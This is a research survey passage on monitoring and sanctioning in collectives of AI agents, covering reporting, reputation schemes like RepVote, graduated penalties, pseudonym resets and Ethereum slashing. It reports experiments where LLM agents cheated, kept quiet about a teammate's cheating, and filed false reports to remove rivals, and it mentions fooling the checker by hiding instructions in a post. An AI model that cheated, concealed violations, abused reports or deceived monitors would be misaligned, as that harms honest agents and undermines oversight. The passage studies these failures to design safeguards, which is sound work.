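Monitoring takes the least effort when agents do it in the course of their own work. A Spanish irrigator near the end of a turn would like to keep the water longer, but the next irrigator is waiting and would like to start early, so each stops the other from cheating. Ostrom described this monitoring as a "by-product" of both farmers' wish to use their full turns. In the Philippines, zanjera members rebuild their dam in teams, each with its own section, so every team can see whether the others are keeping up. *Successfully Governing the Commons* (Trawick 2001) describes a village in the Peruvian Andes where the fairness and openness of the irrigation system give people a strong incentive to obey the rules.

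Hired guards need a reason to be diligent. In the Spanish huertas, guards kept part of the fines. The farmers also monitored the guards and could dismiss a lazy one.

Like the waiting irrigator, some AI agents may discover violations with almost no extra effort, because an agent that builds on another's code has to run it and a buyer has to open what it has bought. The collective benefits only if the agent then tells someone. In a third of Ozer and colleagues' teams, a teammate controlled by the researchers announced in the chat that it had cheated. Of the 420 agents on those teams, 332 read the message, but only about 30% mentioned the cheating in their final reports to the user. The two Claude models did so in 87% to 97% of reports, and the other five models in 0% to 20%. Announcing an auditor made almost no difference to the share of agents that reported the teammate, which was 31% with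 an auditor and 29% without.

The Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated. If this pattern is typical, a collective of models prone to cheating will receive the fewest reports, although it needs them most.

An agent that sees a violation and keeps quiet is free-riding on whoever does report it. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) uses audits and fines to deter this silence. A silent witness expects to lose c + Fa, where c is what it would lose without audits, F is the fine and a is the probability of an audit. Every audit also lowers the auditor's payoff, even if the witness has nothing to hide. But one report is enough to stop an unsafe task, so the auditor doesn't have to get every witness to report.

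Fines for silence may produce careless accusations, so some designs also charge for making them. In the complaints court that Ng and Shen designed for their simulated market, filing a complaint costs 1 unit. A guilty defendant pays 5, of which the victim receives 3, and anyone who files a false or invalid complaint pays a further 2. A victim ends up 2 units ahead after winning and 3 behind after losing, so complaining pays only if the chance of winning is above 60%. That should discourage invented complaints, but it will also deter genuine victims with weak evidence. Bystanders have no reason to complain, since they would pay the fee and receive nothing.

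### Reputation as shared information

Agents can also act on what they see without an official report, by avoiding cheaters and warning others. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents met in pairs. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short verdict on its partner, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to keep it as a possible partner. If the agent's reaction to the meeting was strong enough, it could gossip to a third agent.

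Ren and colleagues used three games: the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does; a voluntary energy-saving scheme; and an investment game in which one agent could break its promise to share the proceeds. They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The figures are the share of agents that cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

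| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four points to what ratings achieved alone. Each agent kept its own ratings, so nearly all the benefit came from agents rating partners they had met and dropping the bad ones, with very little information passing between agents. That may be enough among 20 agents, who soon get to know one another. In a market of thousands, most partners would be strangers, and agents would have to depend on what others told them. The gossip in this experiment would have been a poor guide, because about 90% of it was positive in the energy-saving scheme. The researchers also did not plant any agents to spread false rumours.

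Platforms that do share complaints have to consider how to present them. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), agents reacted the same way to a message that five participants had reported a partner, whether the population was 40, 200 or 1,000. Five complaints from 40 members are alarming, but an honest trader in a market of 1,000 might collect that many by accident. When the message gave a percentage instead, the agents took population size into account. Agents can still judge badly when they have good information. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), some models used what they knew about others' contributions to punish the most conspicuous contributor.

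### Reports as weapons

An irrigator waiting for water gains by stopping a neighbour who really is taking too much. But a business may gain from the removal of any competitor, so it could use false reports to remove honest ones. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied what happens when agents can use reports this way.

Ye and Steinhardt built three simulated environments. In the first, marketing agents write social media posts for their products, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer. The third is a larger version of GovSim's lake, with up to 20 agents and 3,000 fish. The agents' rules are adapted from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Any agent may report any other, and an agent that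 the system removes earns nothing more. Runs lasted up to 15 rounds, and they repeated each setting with eight random seeds.

Half the agents in every run were bad, and there were four kinds of bad agent. For the first kind, Ye and Steinhardt gave a model extra training on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with marketing, chatbots or fishing. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The other three kinds had ordinary training but hostile instructions. Ye and Steinhardt told one kind to win at all costs, gave another the same instruction plus a hint that it could use the enforcement system to eliminate rivals, and explicitly told the last to file reports for that purpose.

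At first, the system removed any agent that anybody reported. The badly trained agents broke the rules in all three environments. They also filed many false reports against honest competitors in the marketing and chatbot environments, although nobody had trained or told them to. One agent reported a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition". In both environments, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

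On the lake, the same badly trained agents filed mostly accurate reports. An overfisher reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real culprit. This supports the idea that monitoring as a by-product works when the watcher gains from stopping violations rather than merely from harming others. The pattern didn't hold for agents instructed to win at all costs, which reported so indiscriminately that most of the fishers were gone within three rounds.

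The chatbot agents made few reports in early trials, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to think about their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. Good and bad agents both received the reminder, but mentioning the two ideas together may have suggested reporting opponents to gain rank. The marketing agents therefore provide cleaner evidence that bad training alone can lead to false reports.

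### Weighing reports by the reporter's record

Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports. The one described so far, which they call Naive, removes every reported agent. Checked passes each report to a small language model, which reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason, and removes the accused only if it finds a clear violation. Every report then requires a check, and a liar whose report fails can try again in the next round. Backfire deals with liars by removing any agent whose report the checker rejects. It also removes honest agents whose reports were mistaken, and those whose correct reports the checker wrongly rejected.

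RepVote keeps a record of each reporter instead. If the checker has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f, the agent's reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

The formula treats a newcomer as if it had filed two valid reports and one false one, which gives it a reputation of 0.67. When an agent reports another, RepVote adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. Once that score reaches 0.67, the checker examines the accused, and RepVote updates the records of all the agents that contributed to the score. One report from a newcomer is enough to start a check, but an agent known for false reports needs others to report the same agent. Reputation only affects which reports lead to a check, and the checker still decides which agents to remove.

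The weakness of RepVote is that an agent can pay for its lies with true reports. EscRepVote, the fifth mechanism, makes this harder by counting false reports more heavily and adding more weight each time. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on, so reputation becomes

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3·f(f + 1)/2)

In their analysis, Ye and Steinhardt also considered a halfway version in which every false report counts as 3. An agent that lies in half its reports fares very differently under the three formulas:

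| Record | Symmetric (RepVote) | Asymmetric (each lie counts as 3) | Escalating (EscRepVote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 valid, 4 false | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 40 valid, 40 false | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The reputation of this half-honest agent settles at 0.5 under the symmetric formula and 0.25 under the asymmetric one, but keeps falling towards zero under the escalating one. To stay at 0.67 or above after f false reports, an agent needs 2f valid ones under the symmetric formula, 6f under the asymmetric one and 3f(f + 1) under the escalating one. An agent that files 300 reports could therefore stay at that level with up to 100, 42 or 9 false reports, respectively.

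EscRepVote penalizes honest mistakes just as severely. One rejected report halves a newcomer's reputation to 0.33, and recovering takes six valid reports. A second mistake raises the total needed to 18, which few agents could reach in 15 rounds. But the agent loses only its influence as a reporter, whereas under Backfire it would have lost its place in the collective.

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of rule-breakers and the share of compliant agents that each mechanism had removed by each round. They plotted one share against the other and calculated a score by dividing the area under the curve by the area that random removals would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better. The best score in each row is in bold.

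| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing: bad training | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing: win at all costs | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing: hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing: order to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
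| Chatbots: bad training | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots: win at all costs | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots: hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots: order to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing: bad training | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing: win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
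| Fishing: hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing: order to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No mechanism won in every setting. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. Backfire won more often, five times to EscRepVote's four, mostly against agents with orders or hints to abuse the system. Such agents lie so often that they are soon removed. But against the badly trained chatbots, Backfire scored 0.72, the worst result of all and worse than removing agents at random. An operator that knows it faces determined liars might choose Backfire, while one that doesn't know what it faces would be safer with EscRepVote.

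Checking reports helped in 11 of the 12 settings. Checked and Naive tied in the other, the last row, although Ye and Steinhardt write that Checked did better in all 12. EscRepVote used less of the checker's time than Checked did in eight settings, but 71% more in one.

Some gaps in the table are too small to mean much. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with four seeds, its score rose from 2.76 to 3.40 against the badly trained marketing agents and fell from 3.93 to 3.13 against the win-at-all-costs chatbots. Its second place in the chatbot setting depends on a lead of 0.06 over Backfire. The score measures how well a mechanism tells rule-breakers from compliant agents, not how many rule-breakers it leaves in place. In some settings, EscRepVote removed them more slowly than its rivals.

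All these scores use the judgments of a language model, GPT-5 mini, as the ground truth for who broke the rules. Ye and Steinhardt compared its judgments with those of a more expensive model and found that the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents. Among the chatbots, GPT-5 mini flagged 80% of the agents that the more expensive model judged guilty and 18% of those it judged innocent. Only 12% of the flagged chatbots were innocent by the more expensive model's standard, but 62% of that population was guilty. If 10% were guilty, the same error rates would make two-thirds of the flagged agents innocent. Any detector will therefore look better when tested on a population in which half the agents are bad than it would in a mostly honest collective.

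The simulations also left out some obvious countermoves. A removed agent could not come back under a new name, but on an open platform a discredited reporter could raise its reputation from 0.02 to 0.67 by opening a new account. The agents also never tried to fool the checker, for instance by hiding instructions to it in a post.

Finally, the agents were either good or bad, with no opportunists that might reform after a mild penalty. They could see who had been removed, but the system didn't tell them who had reported whom or whether the checker had upheld a report. An agent also had no direct way of knowing that its reputation had collapsed. The experiments therefore show how well these mechanisms contain bad agents, but provide little evidence about whether the prospect of a penalty would have changed their behaviour.

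## Graduated sanctions: penalties that rise with repeated offences

With graduated sanctions, a collective can start gently with an agent that might change and still get rid of one that won't. The simplest version has four rules:

1. Every member starts with an offence count of zero.
2. When the monitor confirms an offence, the collective adds one to the member's count and applies the penalty for that count.
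3. After a set number of rounds without a new offence, the collective takes one off the count.
4. If the count reaches the top step, the collective expels the member.

Designers can vary each rule. Pitt and colleagues' simulated institution, for example, had no third rule, so only a successful appeal could lower a member's count. The written rules of the historical commons that De Moor and colleagues studied seldom included graduated penalties.

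To see what the rules do, take a collective in which a member earns 10 units a round and can gain 5 more by cheating. The first offence costs 10 units, the second 20 and the third 40, and the fourth leads to expulsion. The count falls by one after 20 clean rounds. One agent breaks a rule by mistake every 25 rounds and gains nothing from it. Another cheats in every round and never changes. If the monitor catches every offence, the first 100 rounds go like this:

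| Rule | Fines paid by the agent that errs | What becomes of it | Rounds in which the defector cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder with forgetting | 40 | Stays | 4 |
| Ladder without forgetting | 70 | Expelled in round 100 | 4 |
| Fixed fine of 50 | 200 | Stays | 100 |
| Expulsion for a first offence | 0 | Expelled in round 25 | 1 |

The fixed fine would stop an opportunist, which has only 5 units to gain, but not a persistent defector whose owner keeps paying. Graduated penalties expel that defector and keep the agent that breaks rules by mistake, but they allow three more rounds of cheating than instant expulsion would.

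### How fast to forget

Real monitors miss offences, which makes the third rule risky. If the monitor catches a tenth of offences, the constant cheat lasts about 45 rounds on average, against 40 without forgetting. If the monitor catches one in a hundred, the cheat lasts nearly 15,000 rounds instead of 400, because it has an 82% chance of getting through any 20 rounds undetected, and so its count usually falls before it is caught again.

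The collective can fix this by lowering the offence count more slowly. If it takes 500 clean rounds to reduce the count, the cheat is again expelled after about 400 rounds. This does little harm to an agent that errs, because a monitor that misses 99% of cheating will also miss most honest mistakes. A collective that inspects rarely should therefore keep offences on record for a long time.

Evenly spaced mistakes are also lucky for the agent. If it instead has a 4% chance of a mistake in each round, some mistakes come close together. With a perfect monitor and a 20-round memory, the ladder then expels the agent after about 200 rounds on average, even though it never meant to cheat.

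Ladders are most useful against false positives. In the earlier example of monthly checks, nearly half the honest members got at least one flag within a year, but only 0.2% would get four. Expelling members at the fourth flag instead of the first would therefore remove almost no honest ones, but cheats, which the check catches 90% of the time, would last 4.4 months on average instead of 1.1. The 0.2% figure holds only if the errors are independent. If the monitor misreads something an honest agent does routinely, it will flag that agent repeatedly, and the ladder will only delay the agent's wrongful expulsion.

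### Cheap first offences

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, works through an example of graduated sanctions in the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in years of jail. If both players cooperate, they serve one year each, and if both defect, they serve two each. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting therefore saves a player one year whatever the other does.

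Harré gives each player a counter, k, of its past defections. Every time the player defects, its sentence grows by λk years, where λ sets how severe the institution is. Defecting now saves

1 − λk

years, and it stops paying once λk is greater than 1. With λ at 0.4, the first defection saves a full year, the second 0.6 and the third 0.2. The fourth costs 0.2.

A player that looks only at the current round will therefore defect three times, save 1.8 years and then cooperate. A far-sighted player can do the same, because a high count brings no penalty unless the player defects again. Foresight mainly helps it to choose the three best moments to defect. So the example doesn't support Harré's expectation that forward-looking agents, especially AI systems that optimise over long periods, will avoid even the lightly punished early offences.

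Letting the count of offences decay over time makes the problem worse. Harré suggests doing this so that an occasional lapse isn't held against a player for ever. But if the count falls by one after ten clean rounds, a calculating player can defect, behave well for ten rounds and defect again without ever being penalised.

To close this gap, the first penalty has to deter by itself. In the example with fines, the first fine of 10 units outweighs a gain of 5 only if the monitor catches more than half of offences. If it catches a tenth, the first fine would have to exceed 50, which is as harsh as the fixed fine the ladder was supposed to improve on. Later steps add some deterrence for an agent that plans to cheat often, because it stands to lose its place, but an agent that offends only occasionally can ignore them. A ladder that starts with a mild penalty deters such an agent only if monitoring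 is good.

### When exclusion is the only penalty

Some collectives have no fines and can punish members only by excluding them. Exclusion is an awkward penalty for failing to take part, since it has much the same effect as the offence. *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions* (Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, 2023) studied this case in a simulated survival game. The team included Pitt, and the agents were again simple programs rather than language models.

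Ninety agents, a third of them selfish, try to climb out of a pit with 60 levels. An enemy guards each level, and the enemies get stronger on the way up. In each round of battle, an agent can attack, defend or cower. An agent that cowers recovers a little strength and leaves the danger to others. The agents vote on rules about who must fight. They also elect a chair, who can deny rule-breakers a share of the weapons, shields and potions left by beaten enemies.

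Weapons are wasted on an agent that cowers, so excluding it from the loot helps the others. But an agent without weapons can't fight well even if it tries, which weakens the whole group. Blackledge and colleagues varied how long each exclusion lasted and measured the average level the group reached over 30 runs.

When exclusions had a fixed length, the group climbed highest with exclusions of four levels. Exclusions of seven levels or more were as bad as none. Under graduated exclusion, an agent lost its share for one level after a first offence, two after a second and so on, up to a cap. Results improved as the cap rose to five levels, then held steady at higher caps instead of declining.

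A third scheme let the chair adjust exclusions to the offender's health, adding a level for unusually healthy agents and removing one for unusually weak ones. This did better than a fixed length when exclusions started very short, but it also got worse when they started long.

At the best exclusion length, all three schemes did equally well, so Blackledge and colleagues go further than their results when they call graduated exclusion "the optimal strategy". It did protect against choosing too long an exclusion, which is valuable because, as they point out, a real collective can't replay its own history to find the best length. It gave no such protection against a cap of two levels or fewer, which made it practically the same as a short fixed exclusion.

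Blackledge and colleagues believe that no agent reached a five-level exclusion, since it would first have had to serve exclusions of one, two, three and four levels, or ten levels in all. That would explain the levelling-off, because raising the cap from five to ten would have changed nothing. The experiment therefore can't show whether a long exclusion at the top of a ladder is harmless. It also can't show whether the ladder persuaded agents to fight, since groups may have done better only because offenders had time to collect some weapons between exclusions.

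In some runs, a newly elected chair cancelled the previous chair's sanctions, so an exclusion of seven levels might end after three. This unexpected effect of elections made long exclusions much less damaging under the fixed scheme but made little difference under the ladder.

### Graduated against strict punishment

Other models compare graduated with strict punishment and seem to contradict one another, partly because "graduated" has different meanings in them. In this section, it means that a penalty rises with an agent's past offences. A penalty can also rise with the size of the offence or the number of agents offending at the time.

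Iwasa and Lee (2013), in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, found that fines that grow with the size of the offence can maximise everyone's combined payoff if people differ. The lake with five fishers suggests why differences between agents matter. If every catch above 10 tons draws the same fine, an agent that values extra fish enough to pay it might as well take 20 tons as 12. A charge for each excess ton gives that agent a reason to stop at 12. If all the agents were alike, one well-chosen fine could keep them all at 10.

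Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, point out that this model leaves out the cost of punishing. It also treats behaviour as static, so successful strategies can't spread.

The simulation in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) has both features. In it, 2,500 individuals play in groups of four. Each can contribute anything from nothing to its whole share to a common pool, and can then pay to punish the others. A strict punisher imposes the full penalty on anyone who falls even slightly below its threshold, while a graduated punisher reduces the penalty smoothly as the other's contribution rises. Individuals with low scores are more likely to die and be replaced by the offspring of others. This replacement can also represent people dropping a strategy that does badly and copying someone else's.

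After a million generations, graduated punishment produced more cooperation than strict punishment when individuals played with strangers drawn at random, but less when they always played with the same neighbours. Without any punishment, contributions stayed below 7% of the maximum in both settings.

Shimao and Nakamaru explain the difference by comparing what a punisher gains with the resources it uses. Neighbours who fall short of a sharp threshold soon raise their contributions, and the punisher benefits because it meets them again. Among strangers, a strict punisher keeps using the full amount of resources to penalise individuals it may never meet again, some of whom were only just below its threshold. A graduated punisher uses less on these near misses.

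If this carries over to AI agents, a permanent team could use sharp limits, while a market full of strangers would do better with penalties proportional to the offence. It may not carry over, because punishers in this comparison took ten units from their target for every unit they gave up. An individual could also gain from a neighbour's death because its own offspring might fill the gap, an advantage few software agents would have. Shimao and Nakamaru left the punishment of repeat offenders for later work, so their results concern the size of a single offence.

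Couto and colleagues made the penalty depend on how many others were offending. In their model, a group avoids a shared loss only if enough of its members contribute. Some members also pay a tax to maintain an institution that fines those who don't contribute. They compared fixed fines and taxes with ones that rose as more members failed to contribute, keeping the average level the same.

When both the fine and the tax rose in this way, and the risk of the shared loss was low, groups reached their target more than three times as often as they did with fixed amounts. When only the fine rose, more members contributed to the target, but few more were willing to pay for enforcement. The variable tax solved that problem because members paid little to maintain the institution when hardly anyone was defecting. A platform could make a similar saving by inspecting less in quiet periods, as long as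 it could step up inspections quickly.

A laboratory experiment with people comes closest to testing graduated penalties directly. Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, compared strict penalties with penalties that depended on a participant's history of offences. Graduated penalties worked better in the long term. The results also partly supported the idea that sanctions work better when participants choose them than when someone else imposes them, which fits the earlier experiments in which groups that had voted for fines did best.

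A computational planner also arrived at graduated sanctions when it searched for good policies in a simulated common-resource game whose agents were learning how to respond (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024, *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*).

The evidence hardest to reconcile with graduated sanctions comes from an experiment on unreliable information. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) let people pay to punish one another in a long series of public-good games. When everyone could see exactly who had contributed, harsher punishment raised both contributions and net payoffs. When the information contained errors, ordinary punishment left people with lower net payoffs than no punishment, even in the long run, and payoffs recovered only when the punishment was very severe.

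Graduated sanctions begin with mild penalties, and monitors of AI agents will make errors, so the early penalties could fall at the low point of that U. But Ambrus and Greiner varied how harsh punishment could be, not whether it rose with a person's record. A record is especially useful when information is poor, because four flags are much stronger evidence than one. Their result is a better argument against heavy use of mild penalties for single, doubtful offences than against keeping a record of offences.

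### Agents without a memory

A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent, or whoever controls it, knows about the penalty. Many AI agents keep no memory from one session to the next. An agent suspended yesterday may return today with no memory of the suspension.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) presents a set of rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. Penalties start with a warning and rise to a limit on how much the agent can do, a suspension of privileges and finally a ban. Serious offences, such as abuse of the system, count for more than poor contributions. The platform itself enforces the restrictions, so they take effect whether or not the agent understands them.

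Graduated sanctions deter an agent that remembers them or has an attentive operator. They can only contain any other agent, and some steps contain it much more than others. For example, an agent adds 100 false entries a day to the knowledge base, with a check every evening. After the first day it gets a warning, which it forgets. After the second, the platform limits it to 10 entries a day. After the third, the platform suspends it for a week. It adds 10 more entries on its return before the platform bans it. By then it has added 220 false entries, 200 of them before the platform first limited it.

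An immediate ban would have stopped the agent at 100 false entries, but would also have banned any honest agent that the monitor flagged by mistake. Limiting every newcomer to 10 entries a day works better than either an immediate ban or graduated penalties alone, because the agent can then go through every penalty and add only 40 false entries. Johnson similarly proposes giving new agents the smallest possible voting weight, barring them from reviewing others' work, and sending their contributions to a separate queue for closer inspection.

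A platform can also supply the memory that an agent lacks. Johnson would let agents and their operators look up the rules and their own standing, and hold them responsible for doing so. An agent with no memory of an offence may not think to look, so it would be safer for the platform to show the agent its record at the start of each task. In Okamoto and colleagues' tests, a sentence about another company's fine made one model far more compliant. Reminding an agent of its own last fine might have as large an effect, but that would need to be tested.

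Johnson treats broken agents separately from hostile ones. An agent that submits duplicates, makes formatting errors or votes at random probably has a software fault, while one whose votes are consistently biased against good contributions is probably hostile. The platform quarantines a faulty agent, so its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but its offence count stays the same. If nobody repairs the agent within a time limit, it moves to the ordinary ladder of penalties. The limit stops a persistent defector from escaping punishment indefinitely by appearing to malfunction, though such an agent could still gain some time.

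None of this has evidence behind it yet. Johnson simulated 100 agents over 500 rounds, including malicious agents and agents that built up trust in order to exploit it, but none collected enough violations within the 50-round window to receive even the first sanction. Switching the sanctions off produced identical results. Agents with poor records were already losing voting weight, which may have made sanctions unnecessary, or the thresholds may have been too lenient. (The results also list 3% to 7% of honest and broken agents as wrongly sanctioned, which can't be right if nobody was sanctioned.)

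### Starting again under a new name

Graduated sanctions depend on the offence count staying with the offender. If an agent can open a new account for less than its next penalty, it will do that instead of paying. For example, if the fines are 10, 20 and 40 units and a new account costs 15, a rational cheat pays the first fine and abandons the account at the second, so no offence costs it more than 15 units.

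In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem for people on the internet. If new names are free, a collective can't tell a genuine newcomer from a returning cheat, so it has to treat all newcomers with some distrust. Friedman and Resnick modelled this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which newcomers accept worse treatment at first, and showed that no other arrangement could do substantially better while names stayed free.

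Probation has to reduce a newcomer's earnings by more than a cheat gains before it is caught and needs a new name. If cheating brings 5 units a round and the monitor catches a tenth of offences, a cheat gains about 50 units per detection. If newcomers earned 5 units a round instead of 10, probation would have to last more than ten rounds to make starting again unprofitable. With 1% detection, it would have to last more than 100. Honest newcomers would lose the same earnings, though only once.

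This is in tension with Shimao and Nakamaru's finding that milder punishment suits encounters between strangers. Their simulated individuals had no records to escape, so the model couldn't capture the advantage of taking a new name. A market might need both small penalties for small offences and little trust in accounts with no history.

Friedman and Resnick also considered charging for entry and giving each person a single pseudonym that can't be replaced. A trusted body would check that nobody received two, without being able to link pseudonyms to real names. For AI agents, the system would need to identify the operator, since one operator can run thousands of agents. If offences were counted per operator, switching accounts wouldn't reset the count.

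Johnson says that creating another agent costs almost nothing and that a waiting period does little to stop a patient attacker. Each new account has very little voting weight, but enough of them could outvote the trusted members. Johnson suggests limiting how quickly anyone can create identities, charging operators registration fees and using software to look for suspicious patterns of behaviour.

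### Deposits and penalties on Ethereum

The blockchain Ethereum uses deposits to make new identities expensive. Its validators are programs that propose and vote on blocks of transactions. They follow a fixed protocol and are not AI agents, but they belong to many owners, some of whom could profit by cheating. To run a validator, an owner must lock up at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. An owner who loses a validator can open another, but only with a new deposit.

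The penalties vary with the seriousness of the offence. A validator that misses a vote loses roughly what the vote would have earned. If so many validators are absent that the network can't finalise new blocks, their losses grow until it can. The harshest penalty, slashing, applies to validators that contradict themselves, for example by proposing two different blocks for the same slot. At the first such offence, the protocol removes the validator, takes part of its deposit at once and holds the rest for about 36 days.

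Ethereum's Pectra upgrade of May 2025 cut the immediate penalty from 1/32 of the validator's stake to 1/4096. On a stake of 32 ether, the penalty fell from 1 ether to about 0.008. A second penalty follows halfway through the 36 days, and it depends on how much stake the protocol has slashed at around the same time. Each slashed validator loses a percentage of its stake equal to three times the slashed validators' combined percentage of all staked ether. Each therefore loses 3% if together they held 1% of the total, and its whole stake if they held a third or more.

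Here the penalty rises with the number of simultaneous offenders, as in Couto and colleagues' model, and not with repeated offences. A validator can't be penalised for a second offence because the first slashing removes it. The design suits the threat that Ethereum faces, because an attack on the network needs a large share of the validators to act together. An owner who accidentally runs the same validator on two machines can also trigger a slashing, but that accident usually affects few others.

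The same rule would be harder to justify for AI agents that share a model. A faulty update could make thousands of honest agents break a rule on the same day, and each would face the largest penalty for a mistake its operator didn't make. That penalty would give operators a reason to use different models, just as it gives validators' owners a reason to run different software. But operators can diversify only if there are enough good models to choose from, and until then a platform would do better to suspend the affected agents together while it finds the fault.

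## Who does the punishing: peers, managers or an automatic controller

Ethereum's protocol applies its penalties automatically. In many other collectives, a member has to do the punishing and is left worse off for it, so every member is tempted to leave it to somebody else.

An agent in a public-goods game can gain by withholding its contribution. In a small example, five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all five, so each token contributed returns 0.32 tokens to every agent. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 32 tokens. If one agent contributes nothing and the others still contribute everything, it ends with 45.6 tokens and each of the others with 25.6.

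If any agent can pay 1 token to take 3 from another, a punisher can spend 5 tokens to fine the free-rider 15, which is more than the 13.6 it gains by not contributing. If the free-rider then starts to contribute, each of the other four earns an extra 6.4 tokens a round. After one such round the punisher is 1.4 tokens ahead, but the three that didn't punish are 6.4 ahead. Each would therefore rather let another pay for the punishment, which is called second-order free-riding, and if they all wait, nobody punishes. A persistent defector makes the problem worse, because the punisher pays 5 tokens every round and gets nothing back.

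Members can instead pay for enforcement in advance, like a tax. That makes it easier to spot those who don't pay. When agents punish one another directly, an unwilling punisher looks just like a willing one until somebody breaks a rule. However, members who pay in advance also pay in rounds when there is nobody to punish.

### Peers

People can overcome second-order free-riding, at least in the laboratory. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let participants in a public-goods game choose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could pay to penalise those who contributed little. Participants were wary of the sanctioning group at first, but the researchers found that "the entire population migrates successively to the sanctioning institution" (quoted in MindBlog, 2006).

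In a commentary on the experiment, Henrich (2006) describes two ways cooperation can spread between groups. People may copy successful individuals, many of whom are successful because their groups cooperate, or they may move to those groups. Both require people to see how other groups are doing, and the second also requires the freedom to leave.

Guala (2010) accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory but argues that evidence from small-scale societies and historical commons doesn't show people relying on it. The institutions that people develop for themselves typically keep the burden of imposing sanctions low, as with the Spanish irrigators' habit of watching their neighbours.

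In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same choice between groups. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group had an extra 20 tokens for punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on reward gave 1. The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

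The last five models listed in the table are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution, of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Near 0% by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
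| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

All the reasoning models contributed less than the other models, but they didn't all free-ride. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group and never free-rode, though it consistently contributed around half its tokens. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. All these models are now old.

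Every model rewarded more than it punished, while people did the reverse. In this game, a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. GPT-4o never punished, and it earned more per round than Llama-3.3-70B (48.1 tokens against 46.8) despite contributing less. At high effort, o3-mini earned 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed anything.

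The groups that relied most on rewards had few or no free-riders to punish, partly because each agent was playing with copies of itself. This may explain their preference for rewards, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence at all. The preference might be a weakness in a mixed group, where a persistent defector would miss out on rewards but face no other penalty.

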